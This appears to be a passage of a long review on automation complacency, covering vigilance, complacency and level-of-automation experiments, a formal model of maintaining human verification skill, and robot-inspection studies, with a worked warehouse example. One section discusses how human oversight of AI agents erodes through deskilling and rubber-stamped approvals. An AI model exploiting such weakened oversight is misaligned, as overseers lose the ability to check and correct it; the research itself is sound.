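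When workload is low, people's minds may wander from the task. Gouraud and colleagues report a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew the approach to landing and answered questions about what they were thinking. The pilots were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters than planning the flight when automation was higher and they did not need to interact with the system. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may free attention for such thoughts, but caution that mind wandering could instead cause complacency.

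To test the two views, a warehouse could randomly assign experienced pickers either to pack by hand or to watch an arm do it, with no other duties, and plant the same wrong items in the bins for both groups. Researchers would count how many the workers noticed and interrupt them at unpredictable moments to ask what they were thinking about. If relief from routine work helps oversight, the watchers should catch more wrong items than the packers and report thinking about the orders. If they catch fewer and report thinking about unrelated things, the robot has freed their attention without improving oversight.

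The watchers might also concentrate on the orders and still catch fewer errors, perhaps because handling an item reveals things that watching does not. The result could change over time, since spare attention might help in the first week while lost skill does more harm by the second year, so the researchers would need to repeat the test over many months. In some trials, they would need to tell the worker that the arm had failed and ask the worker to finish the order by hand. Because the worker would not have to notice the failure, these trials would test skill separately from attention.

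### Worse oversight with fewer missed errors

Suppose a warehouse replaces a robot arm with a more reliable one, and the arm's operator starts paying less attention.

| In 1,000 picks | Old arm | New arm |
|---|---|---|
| How often the arm errs | Once in 100 picks | Once in 10,000 picks |
| Expected errors | 10 | 0.1 |
| Share that the operator catches | 80% | 30% |
| Expected missed errors | 2 | 0.07 |

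The operator has become much worse at catching errors, but the number that get past her has fallen by a factor of almost 29. Even if she caught nothing, only 0.1 errors per 1,000 picks would get past her with the new arm. A study that measured only her detection rate would show a serious decline, even though the warehouse's customers would receive far fewer wrong items.

The new arm still has the lower expected loss when missed errors are more harmful, as long as the harm is the same for both arms. If each missed error costs £10, the expected loss per 1,000 picks is £20 with the old arm and 70p with the new one. If each costs £10,000, the losses are £20,000 and £700. The new arm becomes worse only if each of its missed errors does more than about 29 times as much harm as one of the old arm's, which means more than about £286 if the old arm's cost £10 each. At £1,000 per error, the new arm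 would lose £70 per 1,000 picks, against £20 for the old one.

Such a gap could arise in two ways. The warehouse's managers might have switched from shampoo to medicines because they trust the new arm. In that case the extra harm comes from the goods, and the old arm would do even worse with the same medicines. Or the new arm might have stopped making small mistakes, such as denting a box, but still make the dangerous ones. The old arm, with its more attentive operator, could be the safer choice for the same goods only in this second case.

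The harm per error also determines whether the operator's weak performance is worth fixing. Raising her detection rate with the new arm from 30% back to 80% would prevent 0.05 missed errors per 1,000 picks. That is worth 50p if each missed error costs £10, and £500 if each costs £10,000. Better oversight can therefore be worth paying for even if the new arm is much safer overall.

An average error rate also doesn't show when errors happen. The new arm might make 1,000 picks a day without a mistake for 99 days, then err once in every 100 picks on the hundredth because a supplier has changed its packaging. Its average would still be one error in 10,000 picks. But the operator would miss seven of that day's ten errors, compared with two missed errors on an ordinary day with the old arm. Over all 100 days, the operator would miss far fewer errors with the new arm, seven against 200, but the warehouse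 might not be able to accept seven in one day.

### A formal model of the capacity to verify

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this conflict between average performance and performance when automation fails. In the model, people and an automated checker look for the same kind of error, as a warehouse inspector and a camera would if both compared packed items with the order. The paper examines how much human skill an organisation will maintain as the checker improves, and what happens when the checker stops working.

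The model measures detection with an index called *d*′, which rises when people catch more errors without raising more false alarms. The squares of the contributions add up:

*d*′² = *B* + *K* + *G*

Here *B* is the evidence that people without special training could use, *K* is the contribution of trained human skill, and *G* is the contribution of the checker. In the paper's numerical example, *G* falls to zero when the checker fails. A fixed share of *K* disappears in each period unless practice or training replaces it. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for to minimise their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors.

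As *G* rises, an extra unit of human skill prevents fewer missed errors while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less skill. This happens even though the managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and, in the main example, their organisation bears the full harm from errors. The table shows Gan and Gan's simulated results for three checkers, each of which fails after a long period of normal operation.

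| Checker | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Detection recovers because the organisation starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails. Over the long run, including periods of failure, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. During failures alone, the organisation with the best checker misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. As in the robot example, better automation reduces missed errors overall but weakens the human fallback.

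Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill an organisation needs in reserve. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to meet its detection target, loses 10% of its skill each period, and starts training only when the checker fails. If training takes four periods to have an effect, the organisation must begin with a skill level of 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. Starting at 1 would leave it with 0.73 by the fourth decision. Retraining staff after a failure offers no protection until the training takes effect, although training already under way would reduce the reserve required.

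Guaranteeing a minimum detection rate can be fairly cheap. In the simulation, requiring the organisation to detect at least half of all errors during any failure adds about 15% to its costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two checkers. The organisation could also tolerate more false alarms during a failure. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases initial detection with the best checker from 21.5% to 50.6%. In a warehouse, the extra false alarms would mean opening many more boxes that turn out to be correct.

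Gan and Gan use these figures to illustrate a mechanism and did not estimate them from any workplace. The result depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. A tool that highlights evidence only an expert can interpret could make skill more valuable. The model also assumes that people and the checker supply independent information, that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that the organisation knows when the checker has failed. New packaging that confuses both the camera and the arm would make errors more common just when the checker fails, and the organisation would then hold too little skill in reserve. The model leaves out situation awareness and how people divide their attention, so it captures Bainbridge's point about skill but not her points about monitoring.

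### Whether the same irony holds for software agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that Bainbridge's irony also applies to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The paper summarises the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at weighing evidence and solving problems, skills they need to judge the agent's work. Beginners may never acquire those skills. The paper also reports that experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

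The parallel is close for skill but looser for attention. Bainbridge's operator struggles to stay attentive because almost nothing happens. The user of an AI agent may face many approval requests and more intermediate steps than anyone could read, and then stop checking closely what they approve. Fewer and better-chosen requests might help that user, but Bainbridge's operator already has too few reasons to intervene.

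Mitchell and colleagues also identify a risk that did not exist in the control room Bainbridge described. Developers commonly use people's feedback to train AI systems, so careless approval could reinforce behaviour that a careful overseer would have rejected.

Theirs is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites concerns chatbots and other AI tools, not long-term supervision of agents. Earlier research on automation may not fill that gap. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 human-factors papers for what they implied about automated office work. It found that the field had concentrated on tasks involving perception and movement, often in emergencies, and concluded that the field's findings could not be applied directly to office processes. A robot arm is closer to the machines in those studies than an AI agent is, because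 its operator also has to perceive a physical situation and act on it in time.

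## Laboratory experiments on monitoring a reliable machine

People who have other work to do often miss an automated system's failures, even after an experimenter has warned them that it can fail. People usually do much better when watching the system is their only task, though their attention still fades over a long watch. Experiments disagree on whether greater reliability by itself makes people less watchful. Researchers mostly keep the machine's share of the task fixed and vary how reliable it is, how long people watch it, or what else they have to do.

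### The fall in detection over a long watch

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals during long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he described a test in which participants watched a pointer move around a clock-like device in single steps and reported its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session, and they became slower to respond. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and have since observed it in cyber-security monitoring, train operation and industrial process control.

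One explanation is that people become more reluctant to report a signal. Suppose a worker watching a robot arm at first spots 80% of wrong items and mistakenly stops the arm for 5% of correct ones. An hour later, she spots only 65% of wrong items. If her false alarms have also fallen, to about 1.8%, she can still tell wrong items from correct ones as well as before (her *d*′ is still about 2.5), but she wants stronger evidence before she stops the arm. If she still stops the arm for 5% of correct items, her *d*′ has fallen to about 2.0, and she has become worse at telling them apart.

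Researchers also disagree about why people might get worse at monitoring. In their 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues cite many studies showing that monitoring is stressful and takes a lot of mental effort, which suggests that people tire. But they also link monotonous tasks to wandering thoughts, which suggests that people have too little to do. Mackworth found that shorter spells of work, breaks and feedback all improved performance, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right, since a break could help someone who is tired or someone who is bored.

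Mackworth's results show how well people sustain attention, but his participants had no machine to rely on. Studying reliance requires a machine that usually deals with the problem itself.

### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, added such a machine in two experiments with 40 people in total. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in detail what appears to be one of these experiments, with 24 participants.

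The participants had three jobs on a simulated flight display. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Automation did the third job, watching four gauges for faults. When a fault pushed a gauge's pointer off-centre, the automation usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

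The simulation produced 16 faults every ten minutes. For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For the other half, it changed every ten minutes.

| Reliability of the automation | Faults it corrected in ten minutes | Faults left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 | 7 |
| Varying | 14 and 9 in turn | 2 and 7 in turn |

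The researchers expected people to make up their minds early about a machine that behaved consistently and then stop questioning that judgement. They told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also to watch for faults that the automation missed.

In the first ten minutes, both groups caught similar shares of the faults that the automation missed. After that, the group with varying reliability did significantly better in every ten-minute block. It caught more than 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. Participants who monitored the gauges entirely by hand caught over 70%, according to the 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues. After 100 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group improved but did not catch up.

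Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not reliability was constant. The previous section cited this early experiment in support of the attention theory.

In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found that when reliability was constant, people whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes were not significantly better or worse at spotting them than people whose automation missed two. Detection improved when reliability changed, but not when the automation simply failed more often, so these experiments don't show that people stop watching a machine because it is highly reliable. Since the two constant subgroups caught similar shares of the missed faults, the one with the less reliable automation would have let through about three and a half times as many.

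The results also don't fit the attention theory neatly. If the varying group caught more faults by taking attention away from the joystick and the fuel, it should have done worse on those tasks, but the researchers found no significant difference. Participants may have had some attention to spare, or the loss may have been too small to detect among 24 people.

A separate experiment in the same report supports the more hopeful view that relief from routine work can improve monitoring. Another 24 people did all three jobs by hand, but for most of them automation took over one job during some ten-minute periods. When it took over the joystick or fuel job, people responded faster to faults on the gauges. They also seemed to detect more faults, although that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The benefit faded with practice. Performance did not suffer noticeably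 when people went back to doing everything by hand, but ten minutes is too short to weaken a skill.

The two experiments are compatible. Taking away a competing task may help people watch the gauges themselves, while automating the gauges may lead people to neglect them for the competing tasks. A warehouse might therefore benefit more from automating Ben's labelling than from automating the picking he is supposed to check.

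### Later experiments and eye movements

Later researchers have repeatedly found that people miss more failures when automation is highly reliable. Merritt and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower but still did worse than when they monitored by hand. These findings conflict with the 1992 result that the level of reliability made no difference. The effect of competing tasks therefore seems better established than the effect of reliability.

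Eye trackers can help show whether a person who missed a failure had looked, since the miss alone doesn't show this. The studies that Merritt and colleagues review mostly suggest that people look less. In one, operators who missed the automation's errors spent less time looking at the part of the screen that showed what it was doing. Gouraud and colleagues cite several experiments in which people made fewer eye movements towards the original information when they used automation than when they did the task by hand.

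Two research teams put the automated monitoring task in the centre of the screen, and participants still became complacent, according to Merritt and colleagues. Where people look is evidently not the only problem, since they can have a gauge in front of them and be thinking about something else. Ben might likewise look up at every box the arm packs while thinking about his next label, and still miss the wrong bottle.

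*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) warns of the same problem in airline training, where instructors increasingly use eye tracking to evaluate how pilots monitor their instruments. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) reports that eye movements differ between people who have disengaged from a supervisory task and people whose vigilance has dropped. If this result holds in other settings, eye tracking could help distinguish boredom from fatigue.

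### Mind wandering

A person who stops watching a reliable machine may turn to other work or let their mind wander. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether a more reliable machine makes mind wandering more common. Sixteen volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, supervised an autopilot as it steered a simulated drone around obstacles.

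Each volunteer did this on two days, for about 50 minutes each time. The autopilot had to avoid 67 groups of obstacles. It chose the wrong side 27 times on one day and five times on the other. About every two minutes, a question appeared on a second screen about whether the volunteer had been thinking about the task, something related to it, or something else.

The volunteers trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating their trust at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.9 for the other. But Gouraud and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people's minds wandered. Time had a clearer effect, with unrelated thoughts rising from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Most of that increase came after the first half-hour, whereas Mackworth saw detection decline fastest before then. The tasks were very different, but the timing gives some reason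 to doubt that mind wandering explains the whole vigilance decrement.

When their minds wandered, the volunteers had smaller pupils, blinked more, and rated the task as less demanding. Gouraud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were taking in less from the screen. The volunteers still caught about 87% of the less reliable autopilot's errors and 92% of the more reliable one's. (The paper swaps these two rates, but volunteers could only have detected an average of 23 errors on the day with 27 errors.) The researchers did not design the experiment to compare performance, so the small difference between the rates means little.

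An experiment with 16 people can detect a large effect but can easily miss a moderate one. Suppose the change in each person's share of unrelated thoughts from one day to the other had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average change across 16 people would then have a margin of error of about 11 points. An observed average of zero would be compatible with a true increase from 35% to 45%, which could matter in a control room. Testing the same people on both days is more informative than splitting them into two groups of eight, but this design still can't rule out an effect of that size.

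The design may also have made an effect less likely. The volunteers had no competing task, and in the 1993 experiments reliability had no effect when there wasn't one. The volunteers also had to click twice for every group of obstacles to acknowledge the autopilot's actions, which gave them something to do about every half-minute. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency might need more time to develop and experienced operators could respond differently.

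### Personality and expertise

If some people are more prone to complacency than others, an employer might want to identify them in advance. In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire for this purpose, the complacency-potential scale. It asks how much people agree with statements about machines, such as that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

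Merritt and colleagues report that scores on this scale have often correlated with task performance and error detection. But they argue that the scale mostly measures trust in particular technologies, some of which, like video recorders, have gone out of use. Singh and colleagues also based the scale's four-part structure on only 139 people, a small sample for that kind of analysis.

Merritt and colleagues therefore wrote ten new statements, which fell into two groups. Attitudes to monitoring predicted how often people said they would check a machine, with the correlation of −0.42 described earlier, but agreement with statements about using machines to lighten a workload did not. Even if that correlation held for real checking, the questionnaire would be a poor basis for choosing staff. Of 100 workers who scored in the better half on it, about 64 would also be in the better half at checking,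 compared with 50 if the warehouse had picked them at random.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it, so hiring experts would not remove the problem either. That conclusion does not establish whether experts are affected as badly as novices. Experts might, for example, check just as rarely but at better moments.

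### Short sessions and frequent failures

The most obvious difference between the experiments and real work is that the machine fails far more often in the experiments. Even the more reliable automation in the 1992 report missed two faults every ten minutes, which would be 96 in an eight-hour shift. The more reliable robot arm in the previous section would fail about once every ten days.

Researchers have a practical reason for using frequent failures. If participants encounter only one failure each, the result for each person is a single hit or miss. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a true detection rate of 80% from one of 60% would then take about 80 people in each group. With dozens of failures per person, a much smaller experiment can measure a detection rate.

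But frequent failures probably also keep people more alert. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving experiment from 2025, trust fell after the automation's first failure and was rising again within ten seconds of the end of the second. A worker who has seen no errors for a month has had no such reminder, so laboratory experiments may underestimate how many failures she would miss. They could also overestimate it, because participants lose nothing if a simulated fuel gauge goes wrong, while a worker beside a robot arm may risk an injury or her job.

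Short sessions are another limitation. The 1992 participants spent only about 100 minutes with the automation running, and the drone volunteers supervised each autopilot for less than an hour. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) found that trust in a reliable system grew in small steps over repeated drives before levelling off, so a single session may end before people settle into their usual habits.

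Most participants were also new to the machine. Those in the 1992 experiment had ten minutes of practice after their training. A worker who has spent a year beside the same robot arm may know that it often mishandles shiny packaging, and look up when a shiny box arrives. She may also hear it drop something, whereas a drifting pointer on a screen makes no sound. Neither would help much if the arm quietly packed the wrong bottle from a bin it had always handled well.

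## Experiments that compare lower and higher degrees of automation

When a machine does more of a task, people usually perform better while it works. They also tend to know less about what is happening and to cope worse after it fails, although these effects are weaker and less consistent. Most evidence for this trade-off comes from laboratory experiments with students. An experiment with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room did not find the trade-off, and researchers disagree about whether the experiment could have detected it.

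### Early experiments on how much control people keep

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, to help with a navigation task. They varied how much control people kept over the decisions, then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do next. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept, and those who handed over more of the decision lost awareness without reporting a significantly lower workload.

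Endsley and Kiris concluded that people had probably shifted from processing information actively to receiving it passively. A worker who chooses a box for each order has to think about how large and fragile the goods are. If the robot arm chooses and she only approves its choice, she can look at the same goods and take in much less. Unlike the theories about skill and competing tasks, this explanation could apply to someone who has lost no skill and has nothing else to do.

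In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested which parts of a task people can safely hand over. They divided the task into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned each part to the person, the computer or both, which produced ten levels from manual control to full automation. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

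Thirty students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received a penalty for each one that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute runs. In two runs, the automation handed control back three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked questions about what was happening.

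While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they planned and chose for themselves and the computer helped carry out their choices. After a failure, students did worst if they had been queuing boxes for the computer to process, taking longer to regain control and dealing with fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students had been concentrating on future boxes and ignoring the present. Similarly, a worker who queues twenty picks for a robot arm might be planning the next twenty when the arm stops at the third.

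Recovery was poor both at level 3, where the student made every choice and the computer carried them out in batches, and at level 8, where the computer made the choices. It did not get steadily worse as the computer did more. Handing over execution seems to have mattered more than the overall degree of automation.

Situation awareness followed a different pattern. Students understood their priorities and progress better when the computer did some or all of the selecting, probably because they had less to do. At level 8, which was one of these levels, students understood the situation relatively well but still recovered badly. These comparisons are fairly weak, however, because the 30 students had two failure runs each, an average of only six runs per level.

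### Partial and full automation of one task

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, compared partial and full reliance more directly. Twelve pilots steered a simulated aircraft, watched a set of lights and gauges, and attacked ground targets. They always did the first two jobs themselves. With full automation, the computer found and identified each target and fired the appropriate weapon. With partial automation, the computer still found and identified each target, but the pilot decided whether to fire.

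Pilots steered most accurately when targeting was fully automated and least accurately when it was not automated at all. They responded to the lights and gauges faster with partial automation (3.28 seconds on average) than with full automation (3.81 seconds), but neither time differed significantly from the time with no automation. Fully automating the targeting therefore seems to have helped pilots steer but not respond to the lights and gauges.

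The computer also chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. With full automation, the pilots together missed only one of these errors. But Hancock had warned them that he would ask how many targets the system had destroyed correctly, and each trial lasted only six minutes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well pilots would notice a rare error on a long flight.

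The experiment shows that noticing an error is not enough for oversight. Pilots with partial automation could refuse to fire the wrong weapon, but those with full automation could only count the mistake afterwards. Hancock recommends leaving the final decision to fire with the pilot.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

Experiments like these are small, and their results do not all agree. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey therefore combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. Each had compared at least two degrees of automation.

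The researchers ranked the machines within each experiment by the two criteria described earlier, how much a machine did within a stage and whether it took on later stages. They could not have used these criteria to rank a machine that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

They also ranked the results. Two machines got different ranks if people performed significantly better with one than the other, and tied otherwise. They then calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, which is +1 if the result always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and zero if there is no consistent relationship. If people recover equally well from the failure of two simpler aids but worse from the failure of a third, more automated one, the correlation is −0.82 rather than −1 because the first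 two tie. Manzey and colleagues found this kind of pattern in their simulated life-support system, where only the most automated of three aids left people worse at working by hand after it failed.

The table shows the average correlations.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
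| Other tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Other tasks, after automation fails | 3 | 0 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The "lumberjack effect" is the tendency for a higher degree of automation to bring larger benefits while it works and larger losses when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to a tree that falls harder the taller it is.

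The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence that it harms situation awareness or performance after a failure. Routine performance was better with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments and worse in only one. Nine experiments measured performance on the main task after a failure. Five of them found that it got worse with more automation, three found little or no relationship, and one tended toward better performance. Situation awareness declined with more automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four and improved in two.

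The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible when a theory makes a clear prediction, but it makes statistical significance easier to reach. Two-tailed tests would have given p-values of roughly 0.06 for failure and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value for routine performance would still have been well below it.

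Ranking also discards a lot of information, because a large effect from a small experiment counts as zero if it is not statistically significant, while a trivial effect counts fully if it is. Some of the coding is hard to follow. Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer selected the options, but the meta-analysis recorded workload in their experiment as rising strongly with the degree of automation (+0.80). If that sign were wrong, the average for workload would be about −0.38 instead of −0.24.

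To measure situation awareness, the meta-analysis combined experiments that questioned participants directly with others in which it treated failing to respond or following bad advice as a sign of lost awareness. But people can also follow bad advice after seeing and discounting the information that contradicts it.

Even if the lumberjack effect were firmly established, more automation could still be better overall. Suppose a more automated robot arm saves a warehouse 30 minutes a day, but each failure takes 40 minutes longer to fix because the operator is less prepared. The warehouse gains time if the arm fails fewer than three times every four days. But if a failure could crush someone's hand, the warehouse might reasonably prefer the less automated arm, even if the more automated one almost never failed.

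### From informing to deciding

Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that the harm grows sharply once a machine goes beyond analysing information and starts to choose actions. In the warehouse, a camera might highlight a bottle that does not match the order and leave the worker to decide what to do. A more automated system might tell her to remove the bottle, or have the arm remove it. The theory predicts that moving from the first system to the second would reduce oversight more than improving the camera's highlighting would.

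Their explanation was that choosing actions may help people keep track of a task, because people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. This resembles Endsley and Kiris's account of active and passive processing.

Six of the 18 experiments compared machines on either side of this boundary. Their average correlation with routine performance was +0.68, somewhat above the +0.51 for all 18. For performance after a failure, the average correlation was −0.90, far stronger than the −0.34 for all 18.

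That second figure rests on only two of the six experiments, the ones that measured performance on the main task after a failure. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch carried out both, so the figure largely reflects one team's work. The researchers also identified the boundary after looking at the results, so it is a promising idea to test in new experiments but not yet an established threshold.

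Endsley and Kaber's results don't fit the meta-analysis well either. Their students understood the task better when the computer selected the options, and recovered worse when they no longer carried out the actions themselves. This suggests that a worker may need to keep doing some of the physical work, while the meta-analysis suggests that she needs to keep making the decisions. Both could be right, since the tasks were different.

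Slides from a 2021 event at the US National Academies nevertheless draw on the idea to recommend that automation support diagnosis rather than decision-making, and that designers choose a lower level of automation over the highest. The slides add that this approach reduces the benefits of automation as well as the harm from its failures.

### Doubts about complex workplaces

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning question whether these findings apply to experienced people doing complicated work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used people other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect of the degree of automation.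 The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the results, but with so few experts it could easily have missed a difference.

Their article responded to David Kaber, who had helped develop the ten-level scale. By their account, Kaber accepted that individual experiments gave inconsistent results and that researchers should study more realistic problems. But he thought levels of automation were still useful to designers, and cited the car industry's adoption of levels of driving automation as evidence. He thought researchers should make the models more detailed instead of abandoning them without a replacement.

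Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help, and gave examples of practitioners who had rejected the levels. Several airlines based policies on a simple hierarchy of automation, then dropped the hierarchy because pilots could switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. These examples show that a single scale can be awkward to use, but people might still cope worse when a more automated machine fails, even if that machine has no clear place on a scale.

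The experiment with the coloured boxes gives some support to both Kaber's call for more detail and his critics' doubts. The overall correlation between degree of automation and recovery was almost zero (+0.03), so the degree alone did not predict how well people recovered. But recovery did differ depending on which part of the task the computer performed.

### The nuclear control-room experiment

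*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a direct test with licensed nuclear operators. Eight crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room and the behaviour of the whole plant. A computerised system helped them carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system. Each crew used four versions of the computerised system, one manual and three with increasing automation. During the scenarios, a valve failed to close.

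The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation will have a lighter workload, poorer situation awareness and more trouble dealing with a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning found that the degree of automation had no effect on workload or on performance during the failure, and that situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

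Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of real operators but argued that the experiment was not a proper test. Their most basic objection was that it tested a fault in the plant, the stuck valve, rather than a failure of the automation. The system guiding the crew through the procedure had not broken down or given bad advice. More automation might well help a crew manage a plant fault if the automation itself is still working.

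Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, answered that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. They reviewed three aviation incidents and accidents that a narrow definition does not cover well. An automated system can behave dangerously even when all its own parts work, for example because a faulty sensor gives it false information. A robot arm that packs the wrong bottle after a supplier changes the label may be working as its programmers intended, but the worker can no longer trust what it does, just as if its software had crashed.

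This is a good reason to study a wider range of failures, but it does not fully answer the objection. To test reliance, the automation's output must become wrong or unavailable, whatever the cause. If the procedure system kept giving sound guidance after the valve stuck, the crews could safely keep relying on it. The experiment would then show that automation did not noticeably weaken their ability to handle a fault in the plant, but it would not test their ability to notice and correct a fault in the automation.

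Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Good ratings could therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant, or an understanding gained only after the crew had worked out what was wrong. This is a serious weakness, because the improvement in situation awareness was the only result that directly contradicted the lumberjack effect.

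The experiment found no effect in its other two results, but eight crews are too few to rule one out. If the change in response time had a standard deviation of 40 seconds across crews, the experiment could easily miss an average slowdown of 30 seconds, which might matter a great deal in a real emergency.

The nuclear operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. Experienced operators may sense a risk that did not affect performance in a few scenarios. But people can also misjudge their own readiness. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving recognised hazards more slowly than active drivers but overestimated how ready they were to respond. The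 operators' ratings are a reason to test the risk again, but they can't substitute for a measured decline in performance.

Wickens and colleagues' remaining objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off. This matters less for human oversight, because clear evidence that more automation made crews worse at handling failures would be useful whether or not the automation had helped them before the failures.

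### What is still in dispute

The lumberjack effect may still hold despite the nuclear result, but the laboratory results do not show that it applies to nuclear operators. Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to complex workplaces an open question. Accidents involving automation show that experienced people can lose track of what a machine is doing, but not that less automation would have made the accidents fewer or milder.

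Expertise is only one possible reason why the crews did not show the effect. They also appear to have had no unrelated task to attend to, and people in the early monitoring experiments detected failures well without one. A valve got stuck in every scenario, so the crews may have been expecting a failure after the first. Students might have coped just as well with more automation under the same conditions.

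A better test would give experienced operators their usual mix of duties and compare versions of an aid that differ only in what they do. In one scenario the aid would recommend a wrong step, and in another it would give correct advice while other equipment failed. The researchers would ask the operators about the plant's current state before the operators solved the problem. If more automation harmed performance only in the first scenario, Wickens and colleagues would be right that it matters which part of the system fails. If it harmed students but not experts in both scenarios, Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about laboratory evidence would be much stronger. The main obstacle would be finding enough licensed crews.

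Researchers would also need to study machines that combine several degrees of automation. A camera might highlight doubtful items while a robot arm selects what to pick on its own, and a worker who had learned to trust the camera might stop checking the arm. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examines, in simulated air traffic control, whether the reliability of a simpler aid affects how well people detect the failure of a more automated one, which experiments that test each aid separately can't show.

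## Experiments with people working beside or supervising robots

In most of the experiments described so far, people worked with a program on a screen. Fewer experiments have used physical robots, and their results support the earlier findings only in part. People who inspected goods after a reliable robot had checked them overlooked more of the defects it had missed, although they appeared to search just as thoroughly. In a staged fire, nearly everyone followed a guide robot that had just led them the wrong way. But people supervising a robot arm let more of its mistakes pass when it performed poorly than when it performed well, which research on complacency would not predict.

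### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other group believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects it had found. The marks were complete and correct for the first 240 pictures. In the last 80, the robot missed five of the 24 defects.

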